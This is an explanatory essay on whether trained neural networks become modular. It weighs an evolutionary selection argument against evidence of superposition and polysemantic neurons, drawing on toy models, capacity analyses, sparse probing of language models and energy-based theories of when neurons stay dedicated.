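# Superposition and the prediction that trained neural networks become modular

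## Why trained networks were expected to be modular, and what superposition seems to show

Modularity is the degree to which a system splits into parts that work largely independently, so that a change to one part leaves the others working. Organisms are highly modular. An animal has a separate heart and liver, for example, rather than one organ that does both jobs. It is harder to tell how modular an artificial neural network is, because nobody designs its internal structure. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well, and researchers then have to find out what structure has formed. If the network is modular, they can study it one part at a time and perhaps remove one ability without harming another. Otherwise, any explanation has to cover the whole network.

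An argument borrowed from evolutionary biology predicts that trained neural networks become modular. Superposition looks like strong evidence against this. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so most of the network's units help represent several unrelated features.

### The selection argument

The prediction starts from what evolution or training rewards and needs no look inside any particular system, which is why its proponents call it a selection argument. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a short version in *Evolution of Modularity*, an essay on a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook of systems biology. Spelled out, it goes like this:

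1. The environment varies in separable parts. An animal's food supply can change while the air it breathes stays the same.
2. A system whose own parts match those of the environment can adapt by changing one of them. In a tangled system every piece takes part in everything, so a repair in one place causes damage in others.
3. Fewer changes make for a faster search. If the part in question holds a tenth of the system's parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions to explore.
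4. So a process that searches for good systems will find the matching ones sooner, or keep them longer when the environment changes again.

Alon's biological examples, as Wentworth relays them, fit the argument reasonably well. Bacteria that swim towards some chemicals and away from others face many combinations of chemical, speed and energy budget, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. Ribosomes, the machines that assemble proteins inside cells, do a job that hardly varies, and most of their pieces have no obvious function of their own. The ribosome is the more telling example because the argument predicts it not to be modular. But Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence that natural environments vary in the way the argument requires.

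Step 1 also needs a definition of a modular change in the environment. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research on AI risk, tried to supply one in 2022, mentored by Wentworth, and CallumMcDougall (2022) collected the results in *Selection Theorems*. Take two loss functions, $L_1$ and $L_2$, each measuring how badly a network does at one version of a task. The switch from $L_1$ to $L_2$ is modular if there exist two networks, $N_1$ good at the first version and $N_2$ good at the second, whose parameters differ only inside a single submodule.

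This definition turned out to be too broad. One reader pointed out that a large network can often do a task with a tenth of its parameters. Any two tasks would then count as differing "modularly", because both solutions could use the same tenth and leave the other nine-tenths unchanged. Even a sound definition would establish only that a modular solution exists. Experiments would still be needed to determine whether a search would tend to find it.

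### Changing goals and costly connections

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon ran the founding experiments in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They proposed that modules come from modularly varying goals, where the task keeps changing but every version combines the same subtasks. They evolved simulated logic circuits with a new goal every 20 generations, as well as small neural networks whose input was a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half counted as a right object. Under the fixed goal "left AND right", evolution produced non-modular networks. When the goal alternated between "left AND right" and "left OR right", the evolved networks had one module for each side and a small final stage that combined the two outputs. Only the final stage had to change when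 the goal switched.

Changing goals also sped up evolution, which seems odd because the circuits had to change their behaviour every 20 generations. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) suggests a mechanism for the speed-up, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

To compare networks, researchers in this tradition use the modularity score Q, which comes from the general study of graphs. It takes a set of nodes, the edges between them and a division of the nodes into groups, and measures how many more edges fall inside the groups than chance would give:

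$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{v,w}\left[A_{vw}-\frac{k_v k_w}{2m}\right]\delta(c_v,c_w)$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges, $A_{vw}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $v$ and $w$ and 0 otherwise, $k_v$ is the number of edges at node $v$, and $\delta(c_v,c_w)$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $k_v k_w/2m$ is roughly the expected number of edges between $v$ and $w$ if the network were rewired at random with each node keeping its number of edges. Two triangles joined by a single edge have a Q of 0.36 if each triangle is a group, and 0 if all six nodes form one group. A network's score is the highest Q that a search over possible divisions can find. Variants exist for directed edges, and a normalised version compares the network's Q with the average for random networks.

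For a neural network, the nodes are neurons and the edges are the connections between them. These connections have weights of different sizes and signs, so researchers have to decide how to convert them into edges, and the AI Safety Camp team found no method that seemed fundamentally right. For example, two strong connections can cancel each other exactly and still count as two edges.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the retina task but held the goal fixed. They hypothesized that modularity is a by-product of connection cost. Wiring takes material to build and energy to run, and a network with few, short connections tends to form clusters. In the press materials for the paper, Clune compared this to roads, which are dense within cities and sparse between them because long roads are expensive.

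They evolved one set of networks for performance alone and another for both performance and a low connection cost, defined as the sum of squared connection lengths. The cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions. After 25,000 generations on the task "left AND right", the median Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs were in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. When they switched the goal once to "left OR right" for networks that had mastered the original task, those evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

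These results support step 2 of the argument well, but step 4 less well. Clune and colleagues found perfectly performing networks across a wide range of cost and modularity, so selection for performance on a fixed task doesn't favor the modular ones unless connections also carry a cost. That cost also raised Q on a task with no separable parts (detecting whether any four pixels were on), though by less than on the retina task. Some of the modularity that a connection cost produces therefore does not come from the structure of the environment, and a high Q alone is weak evidence that a network's parts match the parts of its task.

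The AI Safety Camp team tried to replicate the 2005 neural-network experiment behind the changing-goals version and could not. Their networks came out non-modular whether the goal stayed fixed or alternated, under a wide range of mutation rates, selection rules and population sizes. They did not attempt the logic circuits, and they chose parents by a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon had used, but an effect that is supposed to explain modularity across biology should not depend on how the parents are chosen.

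Their explanation was fine-tuning. A tangled network may exist that happens to need an even smaller change than the modular one to get from AND to OR, and switching repeatedly between the same two goals would select that network. A modular design has the advantage on new changes, which is what the single switch in the 2013 experiment tested. The team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set, all with the same subtasks, and never repeating one. They also allowed that their search might have failed to find the modular solutions.

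Clune and colleagues also tried modularly varying goals without a connection cost. At the most favourable rate of change, this produced about as much modularity as the connection cost had, but the effect weakened at slower rates. These results are hard to reconcile with the fine-tuning explanation as a general rule. They make the failed replication look more like evidence that the effect is fragile than evidence that it doesn't exist.

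Wentworth still concludes that goal-directed systems in general, including trained deep-learning systems, should tend towards modular structure that reflects their environment. The evolved networks were tiny, and none learned by gradient descent, the method of many small corrections used to train modern AI, so it is unclear whether the argument applies there. Penalising connections does have an effect outside simulated evolution. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks that learned navigation tasks from reward developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the penalty on connections rose, although too high a penalty ruined their performance.

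### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activations of all $d$ neurons in a layer form a list of $d$ numbers, which is a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space.

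A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. The term is surprisingly hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively used one of them, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also hold that networks mostly represent features as directions in activation space. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the layer's activations are $x_1W_1+x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the features' directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen".

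Networks would be easier to interpret if each of these directions ran along one of the axes, because each neuron would then stand for one feature. Some directions do, and many neurons in the early layers of image classifiers detect curves and little else. But many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Lawrence Chan's essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions one in a vision model that responds to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. That figure counts neurons that are easy to describe, and a neuron can be hard to describe without being polysemantic.

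Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A layer has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions from which each feature can still be read. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) states that a layer of dimension $n$ may represent many more than $n$ features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions, where red is at $(1,0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Reading red along its own direction gives 1 when only red is present, but $-\tfrac12$ when only green is. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and a ReLU removes it here because it is negative. In general, a network can tolerate interference as long as its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs,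 because few features are then present at once to interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Once features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature, by the pigeonhole principle.

### The objection

Set beside the selection argument, all this suggests a short refutation:

1. A module needs parts of its own, which other modules do not use.
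2. In a network with superposition, unrelated features share most of the neurons.
3. Therefore such a network has no modules.

The usual methods make it easy to infer that a network whose units respond to mixtures is not modular. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often look for modules by testing whether single units respond to one function and ignore another. Networks with mixed units fail this test. Saha and colleagues argue that the negative verdict confuses a lack of specialised neurons with a lack of modular computation, when the computation can be modular even if individual neurons are not specialised.

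The problem is in premise 1. Premise 2 bears on it only if "parts" means neurons or individual weights, and the selection argument doesn't require that. It requires only that the system be able to adapt by changing one part, whatever the parts are. Researchers treated neurons as the parts because calculating Q requires choosing nodes, and neurons were the obvious choice.

That choice matters even in a very small network that copies input $x_1$ to output $y_1$ and input $x_2$ to output $y_2$ through two hidden neurons with no ReLU. In one version, each hidden neuron carries one input, so the connections form two separate chains and Q is 0.5. In another, the hidden neurons carry $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, and the last layer undoes the mixing. Both versions give the same outputs for every input, but in the second, each hidden neuron connects to both inputs and both outputs, no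 division into groups gives a Q above 0, and deleting either neuron damages both outputs. The two jobs are still just as separate, because deleting the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in the hidden layer's activation space, instead of a neuron, removes $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged.

Both hidden neurons in the mixed version are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because the hidden layer has two dimensions for two features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point about rotations in general, and therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions rather than by neurons. The example would not work with a ReLU on the hidden layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Training then somewhat favors features that line up with those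 axes, though they often don't.

So a polysemantic neuron is compatible with perfect modularity. But a rotation cannot undo real superposition. With three colours in two dimensions, no rotation gives each colour its own axis, and deleting red's direction also removes part of green and blue. A defender of modularity therefore cannot just reply that the modules are all present but rotated.

Premise 2 also has a weakness. Superposition involves features sharing neurons, but a module is defined by its job, and one job may use many features. If a group of neurons only recognises dogs, and the features that share it are all breeds of dog, the group may still be a good module at the level of neurons. The objection holds only if features from different jobs share neurons. The poetry-and-dice neuron suggests that they do, but counting polysemantic neurons cannot show how often this happens, because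 the count does not include which features work together.

### Four levels at which to look for modules

If parts need not be neurons, the claim that a network is modular is incomplete without specifying the level at which parts are defined. Each of the four main candidate levels has its own form of ablation, the practice of removing a part to see which of the network's abilities depend on it.

| Level | What a part is | How to remove it |
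|---|---|---|
| Neurons | A group of neurons | Set their activations to zero |
| Subspaces | A set of directions in a layer's activation space, which may cut across every neuron | Delete the portion of the activations that lies along those directions |
| Features | A group of feature directions, drawn from a list that may be longer than the layer has dimensions | Subtract what those features contribute to the activations |
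| Parameter components | One or more of a set of vectors that add up to the network's weights, few of which matter on any one input | Subtract those vectors from the weights |

The double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues take from neuroscience, is a good standard of proof at any of these levels. Removing part A must harm function A and spare function B, and removing part B must do the reverse. The first result alone is not enough, because function A may be so fragile that any damage would have harmed it.

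The levels differ in how many modules they allow. A layer of $d$ neurons can be divided into at most $d$ groups that share no neurons, and its activation space into at most $d$ independent subspaces, so modules of these kinds can be strictly separate but are limited in number. A layer can represent more than $d$ features, but only if they overlap. There are more weights than neurons, with $d^2$ connections between two adjacent layers of $d$ neurons, so dividing up the weights might separate components that overlap in the activations. Shi and colleagues review methods for working with both features and weights. Sparse autoencoders, which are wide auxiliary networks, rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions, and parameter decomposition splits up the trained weights themselves.

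## How packing features together produces shared neurons

When a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, training can either drop some features or give features overlapping directions, which causes some interference. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show when each happens. The objection to modularity holds only if features from different jobs end up on the same neurons. This condition is the objection's weak point, and the network's behaviour bears on it too.

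### The toy model

The network has to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and reproduce it on the other side. Its input $x$ has $n$ entries, one for each feature. Each feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the input into a hidden layer $h=Wx$ with only $m$ dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

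$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and $b$ is a list of learned constants called biases. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

The weights reflect that some features help with a real task more than others. Because the researchers chose the features, they could check exactly which ones the trained network represented. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of features to check against.

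In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the $m$ most important features in $m$ dimensions, however sparse the features were.

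### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a case simple enough to check by hand. Two features each have an independent 5% chance of being present, and each has a strength of 1 when present. The hidden layer has one dimension. The first feature's direction is $+1$ and the second's is $-1$, so $h=x_1-x_2$. The network reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

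| Features present | Share of inputs | $h$ | Readout of the two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0, correct |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0, correct |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1, correct |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0, both wrong |

When both features are present, they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. This is the only source of error, and the expected squared error is $2\times0.0025=0.005$. If the network instead uses the whole dimension for the first feature and always outputs zero for the second, it is wrong on the 5% of inputs that contain the second feature, for an expected squared error of 0.05. Outputting the second feature's average value instead of zero only reduces this to 0.0475. Sharing the dimension therefore produces about a tenth as much error as dropping a feature. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the expected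 error is $2p^2$ for sharing and $p$ for dropping a feature, so the relative advantage of sharing grows as $p$ shrinks.

Sharing works much less well with a linear readout. Half of the variation in $h$ comes from the second feature, and a linear readout cannot separate it from the half that comes from the first. A linear readout can therefore explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however sparse they are. The ReLU readout explains a fraction $1-p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which is about 95% here and approaches 1 as the features become sparser. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, can thus do badly on a feature that the layer represents well.

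### When a feature shares, and when it drops out

Larger versions of the toy model face the same trade-off. When features are very sparse, nearly every input that contains anything contains a single feature, so errors on those inputs dominate the loss. With the feature at full strength, they add up to:

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

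The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the interference from feature $i$ in the readout of feature $j$. With no bias, directions 90° or more apart don't interfere on these inputs because of the ReLU. A slightly negative bias also prevents interference between directions a little closer together, but it weakens the readout of feature $j$. In the linear network the interference term is $I_j(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$, which penalises overlap of either sign, so storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile.

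Elhage and colleagues studied how networks handle two features when they have only one dimension. They varied how often the features were present and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They compared three solutions: $W=(1,0)$, which drops the second feature, $W=(0,1)$, which drops the first, and $W=(1,-1)$, which stores both. The loss of each solution changes smoothly with importance and sparsity, but the best solution changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. They call this abrupt change a phase change, as in physics. Trained networks switched between dropping a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension at about the same levels of importance and sparsity as the researchers had calculated.

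Shi and colleagues report an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published alongside the original paper, that gives another solution besides these three candidates for the version without biases. When both features are important and frequently present, both weights settle near $1/\sqrt2$, and the network stores something like the sum of the two features and cannot tell them apart. The sharpness of the transition may be specific to this model. In a different small network, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found a smooth change from dedicated to shared neurons as the frequency of the features varied.

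### Dividing up the dimensions

A feature that shares a dimension gets only a fraction of it. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define this fraction as the feature's capacity:

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The denominator includes the case $j=i$, so capacity is 1 when no other feature's direction overlaps with $W_i$ and falls as the overlaps grow. A feature the network ignores has capacity 0. The two features at $+1$ and $-1$ each have capacity ½, and three colours spaced evenly in two dimensions each have capacity $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed that number.

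The network must therefore divide a fixed budget of capacity among features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when it already has one, and it gets nothing if the reduction would be smaller even at zero capacity. Features share only if returns diminish, meaning that each equal increase in capacity helps a feature less than the last. If returns increase, every feature ends up with a full dimension or none.

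Scherlis and colleagues exactly solved a model that squares its hidden activations instead of applying a ReLU. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of the squared features. Features share dimensions in this model only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Sparse features have a high kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally large. For example, a feature that is $+a$ on 2.5% of inputs, $-a$ on another 2.5%, and zero otherwise has a kurtosis of 20. When all the features are like this, the most important feature that shares dimensions can be up to 9.5 times as important as the least important one that does.

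A feature with low capacity can still be readable. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so each feature in a wide layer might have a tiny capacity and interfere only slightly with any other. Shi and colleagues cite bounds on the width needed for a single linear map to read every feature to a fixed accuracy. This width grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. The limit of one half in the previous example therefore comes from having a single dimension, and linear probes can work well on superposed features in wide layers.

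### Which features end up together

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a 30-dimensional hidden layer on 400 equally important features. The features' capacities clustered at certain fractions, each corresponding to a shape: ¾ to a tetrahedron, ⅔ to a triangle, ½ to a pair of opposite vectors and ⅖ to a pentagon. Many of these shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

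These groups resemble modules, since deleting one of the subspaces would leave the features in the others intact. But features are grouped because they pack well together, and they need not serve a common function. The grouping also depends on the network. In the squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were at least partly a quirk of their own model.

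Features in real data are not independent, as they were in that experiment, and this affects which ones overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions. With two groups of ten such features in ten dimensions, the directions within each group were almost perpendicular, so nearly all the overlap was between features from different groups. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Both results follow from the two-feature example, where sharing causes an error only when both features are present.

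The toy model predicts that features will overlap with others that rarely accompany them, and whether this sharing crosses the boundaries between jobs depends on the data. If a job uses features that tend to be present together, such as the fur, ears and eyes of an animal, packing will keep them from overlapping with one another and make them overlap with features from other jobs. The objection to modularity depends on this kind of sharing. But if a job consists of choosing between alternatives, such as breeds of dog, its features are rarely present together and can be packed with one another with little interference, so the sharing could stay within the job.

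### From shared directions to shared neurons

The hidden layer of the toy model has no ReLU, so it has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there to study neurons. They gave this network ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 copies and examined the best one.

When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, the network dedicated one neuron to each of the five most important features and dropped the others. When features were present on 20% to 50% of inputs, three had a dedicated neuron each, and the remaining two neurons represented three more features in a kind of binary code. The number of dedicated neurons kept falling as features became sparser, and below about 8% every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% and below, each feature corresponded to one of the ten pairs that five neurons can form.

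So one layer can contain both dedicated and shared neurons, and more important features are more likely to have their own neuron. But a significant weakness of this experiment is that the task doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. The network will bypass the ReLU when possible, for example by learning large positive biases that keep every neuron in the range where a ReLU has no effect. A related experiment avoids this problem by having the network compute absolute values, which requires the hidden ReLUs.

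### Shared neurons without superposition

Not every polysemantic neuron is a result of packing. The simplest alternative is rotation, as in the two-neuron network that copied its inputs.

Two features can also end up sharing a neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature aligns slightly better with one neuron than with the rest. If training penalises the total size of the activations, this small lead grows. Learning to represent a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty reduces them all by the same amount, so large weights grow and small ones vanish until a single neuron represents the feature. If two features start out most aligned with the same neuron, it can end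 up representing both.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of colliding, meaning that they start out closest to the same neuron. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we can expect about $n^2/2m$ collisions. In half of them, the two weights have the same sign, and interference drives one of the features away. In the other half, the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, and both features stay. The result is roughly $n^2/4m$ shared neurons. For 256 features, this is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues' experiments over this range matched the estimate well. But their training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If the features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors, which would push training toward separating them.

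For modularity, incidental sharing falls between rotation and superposition. Changing the axes cannot separate two features that point in opposite directions, but the layer has enough room to represent them separately. Training did not reach that solution.

Other proposed causes involve training methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, mentions random noise during training, which can lead a network to represent the same thing redundantly across several neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) adds the practice of splitting words into fragments, since the same fragment can occur in words with quite different meanings.

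Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class of text in several datasets. For a dataset with two classes, the sets overlapped by more than 60%. But two random sets of that size would overlap by 30%, and two classes of text from one dataset can have a lot in common, so a neuron could respond to both by detecting something they share. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem with words that have several senses. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks might look polysemantic when it is just detecting the word "bank".

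According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition and its rivals each contribute to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

### The evidence in language models

The best-known early evidence that language models pack features into shared neurons comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The paper used sparse probing to study seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only $k$ of a layer's neurons. With $k=1$, it finds the neuron that best indicates a feature, and raising $k$ shows whether a combination of neurons indicates the feature better.

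Gurnee and colleagues' main test of superposition used compound words. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "social security" is two tokens whose joint meaning has little to do with either one. For each of 21 compounds, the researchers looked for neurons that responded to the compound but not to phrases containing only one of its words. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly, but when they checked these neurons on a much wider range of text, each one also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases.

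Three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security". Each also responded to many other phrases, some more strongly, but those phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Phrases are unusually well suited to this kind of packing because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. This rules out the error in the two-feature example, which occurs when both features are present at once.

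The weights provided some independent evidence of packing. A simple model of packing phrases into few dimensions predicts neurons with large input weights and large negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and had almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. They did not claim that these neurons were definitely monosemantic, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the samples.

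These results support the toy model's prediction that dedicated and shared neurons coexist. They are weaker evidence against modules made of neurons, because recognising phrases could be one job even if the phrases that share a neuron have unrelated meanings. Gurnee and colleagues describe this job as merging tokens into more meaningful units. A group of early neurons that did nothing else would be a module, much as a group that recognises dog breeds would be.

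Three neurons could also do better than one because the feature is a combination of simpler features, each with its own neuron. For example, a model could identify living female footballers from separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". None of these would indicate the combination well alone, but together they would, without any superposition. Each compound-word neuron activates on a wide variety of phrases, which makes this explanation less plausible for "social security", but the probe results don't rule it out.

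Gurnee and colleagues did not show that any layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They tested 21 compound words in layers with thousands of neurons, so each word could have had its own neuron. A model probably recognises far more phrases than one layer has neurons, but nobody has counted them. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders with as many as 34 million latents on a single language model, but they choose the number of latents, so it is not a count of the model's features.

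To establish that a trained network uses superposition, researchers would have to fix a list of features, a type of readout and an acceptable error, and then show that one readout of that type recovers more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no such result for any trained network outside toy settings. They list it as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one.

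## Which training pressures favour dedicated neurons and which favour shared ones

Whether features share neurons depends on the task, what training penalises and how much capacity the network has. The task's effect is a particular problem for the selection argument, because an environment that is supposed to produce modules can also encourage superposition.

### Separable environments and sparse features

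The selection argument assumes an environment whose parts vary separately. Many such parts are also irrelevant most of the time. A language model's training text includes French, chess notation and tax law, but rarely all in one passage. The features for each subject are therefore sparse, and features for different subjects rarely occur together. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, both properties let features overlap with little added error.

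In an extreme case, there are ten jobs, and exactly one comes up on any input. Each job has five features, all present whenever the job comes up. A layer can group the jobs into pairs and store each pair in five dimensions, with one job's features pointing in the positive directions and the other's in the negative directions. A ReLU can then read all 50 features from 25 dimensions without error, because the two jobs in a pair never come up together. Unrelated jobs therefore share dimensions, as the objection to modularity requires.

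The toy model suggests that separate jobs favour shared neurons only if each job is also rarely needed. The two halves of Kashtan and Alon's retina task are separate, but both matter on every input, so a network has little to gain from storing them in superposition. Natural environments probably contain both rare jobs and jobs that matter all the time.

### Energy costs and the range of the data

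Neurons can also end up mixed when a network has plenty of them. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this happens in a simple linear network. The network receives a list of variables $s$, called sources, encodes them in a layer of neurons $z$, and has to recover them perfectly:

$$z=W_{\text{in}}s+b_{\text{in}},\qquad s=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}},\qquad z\ge 0$$

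The theory's solution is the network that manages this with the least energy, defined as the average of $\lVert z\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the squared weights. The two constraints come from biology, where firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy. Their machine-learning counterparts are the ReLU and weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. There are more neurons than sources, so the sources don't have to share neurons. Dorrell and colleagues call the network modular if each neuron depends on at most one source, which is modularity at the level of neurons.

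Because activations cannot be negative, each neuron needs a bias large enough to keep it at or above zero on every input, and a larger bias uses more energy. Whether the separate or mixed design is favoured depends on which needs smaller biases. Suppose two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each range from −1 to 1. The neurons carry $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the separate design, and $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ in the mixed design. The squared weights have the same sum in both designs, so only the activity differs.

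| Values of $(s_1,s_2)$, all equally common | Bias per neuron, separate | Bias per neuron, mixed | Energy, separate | Energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
| (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1), (0,−1) | 1 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

In the top row, both sources can be at their lowest value at once, so a mixed neuron needs a bias large enough to offset both. In the bottom row, the sources never reach their lowest values together, so a smaller bias is enough and mixing saves energy. The sources are uncorrelated in both rows, so correlation cannot explain the difference.

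The general condition has a geometric form. After subtracting each source's mean, and flipping its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, define a matrix $F$ with

$$F_{jj}=\bigl(\min s_j\bigr)^2,\qquad F_{jk}=-\langle s_js_k\rangle\ \ (j\neq k)$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the data. The points with $y^{\top}F^{-1}y=1$ usually form an ellipse. Each neuron is dedicated to one source if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. In both rows of the table the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square in the top row contains it and the diamond in the bottom row does not. Data can therefore lose a small slice at a corner without any effect, as long as the cut does not reach the ellipse. If every corner of the range occurs, the neurons are always dedicated,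 even if the sources are statistically dependent. Earlier work had proved this only for independent sources.

In tests on linear networks, the condition correctly predicted which datasets would give dedicated neurons, while a measure of statistical dependence did not. Removing a single data point could change the outcome. Dorrell and colleagues also tested networks that the theorem does not cover. In one task, a ReLU network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Separate hidden neurons represented the two answers only when the biological constraints were applied. Removing combinations of answers at the corners of the range made neurons mix the two answers much more, but removing combinations on the diagonal did not. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than removing the corners, even when both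 made the two answers equally informative about each other.

The theory is also consistent with two differing results on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that track an animal's position. In one experiment, these cells kept a purely spatial code when the animal learned where to find rewards. In another, they began responding to both position and reward. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but some combinations were impossible only in the second. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to output their position and displacement from a reward. Neurons became shared only when every training room had its reward in one of two fixed places.

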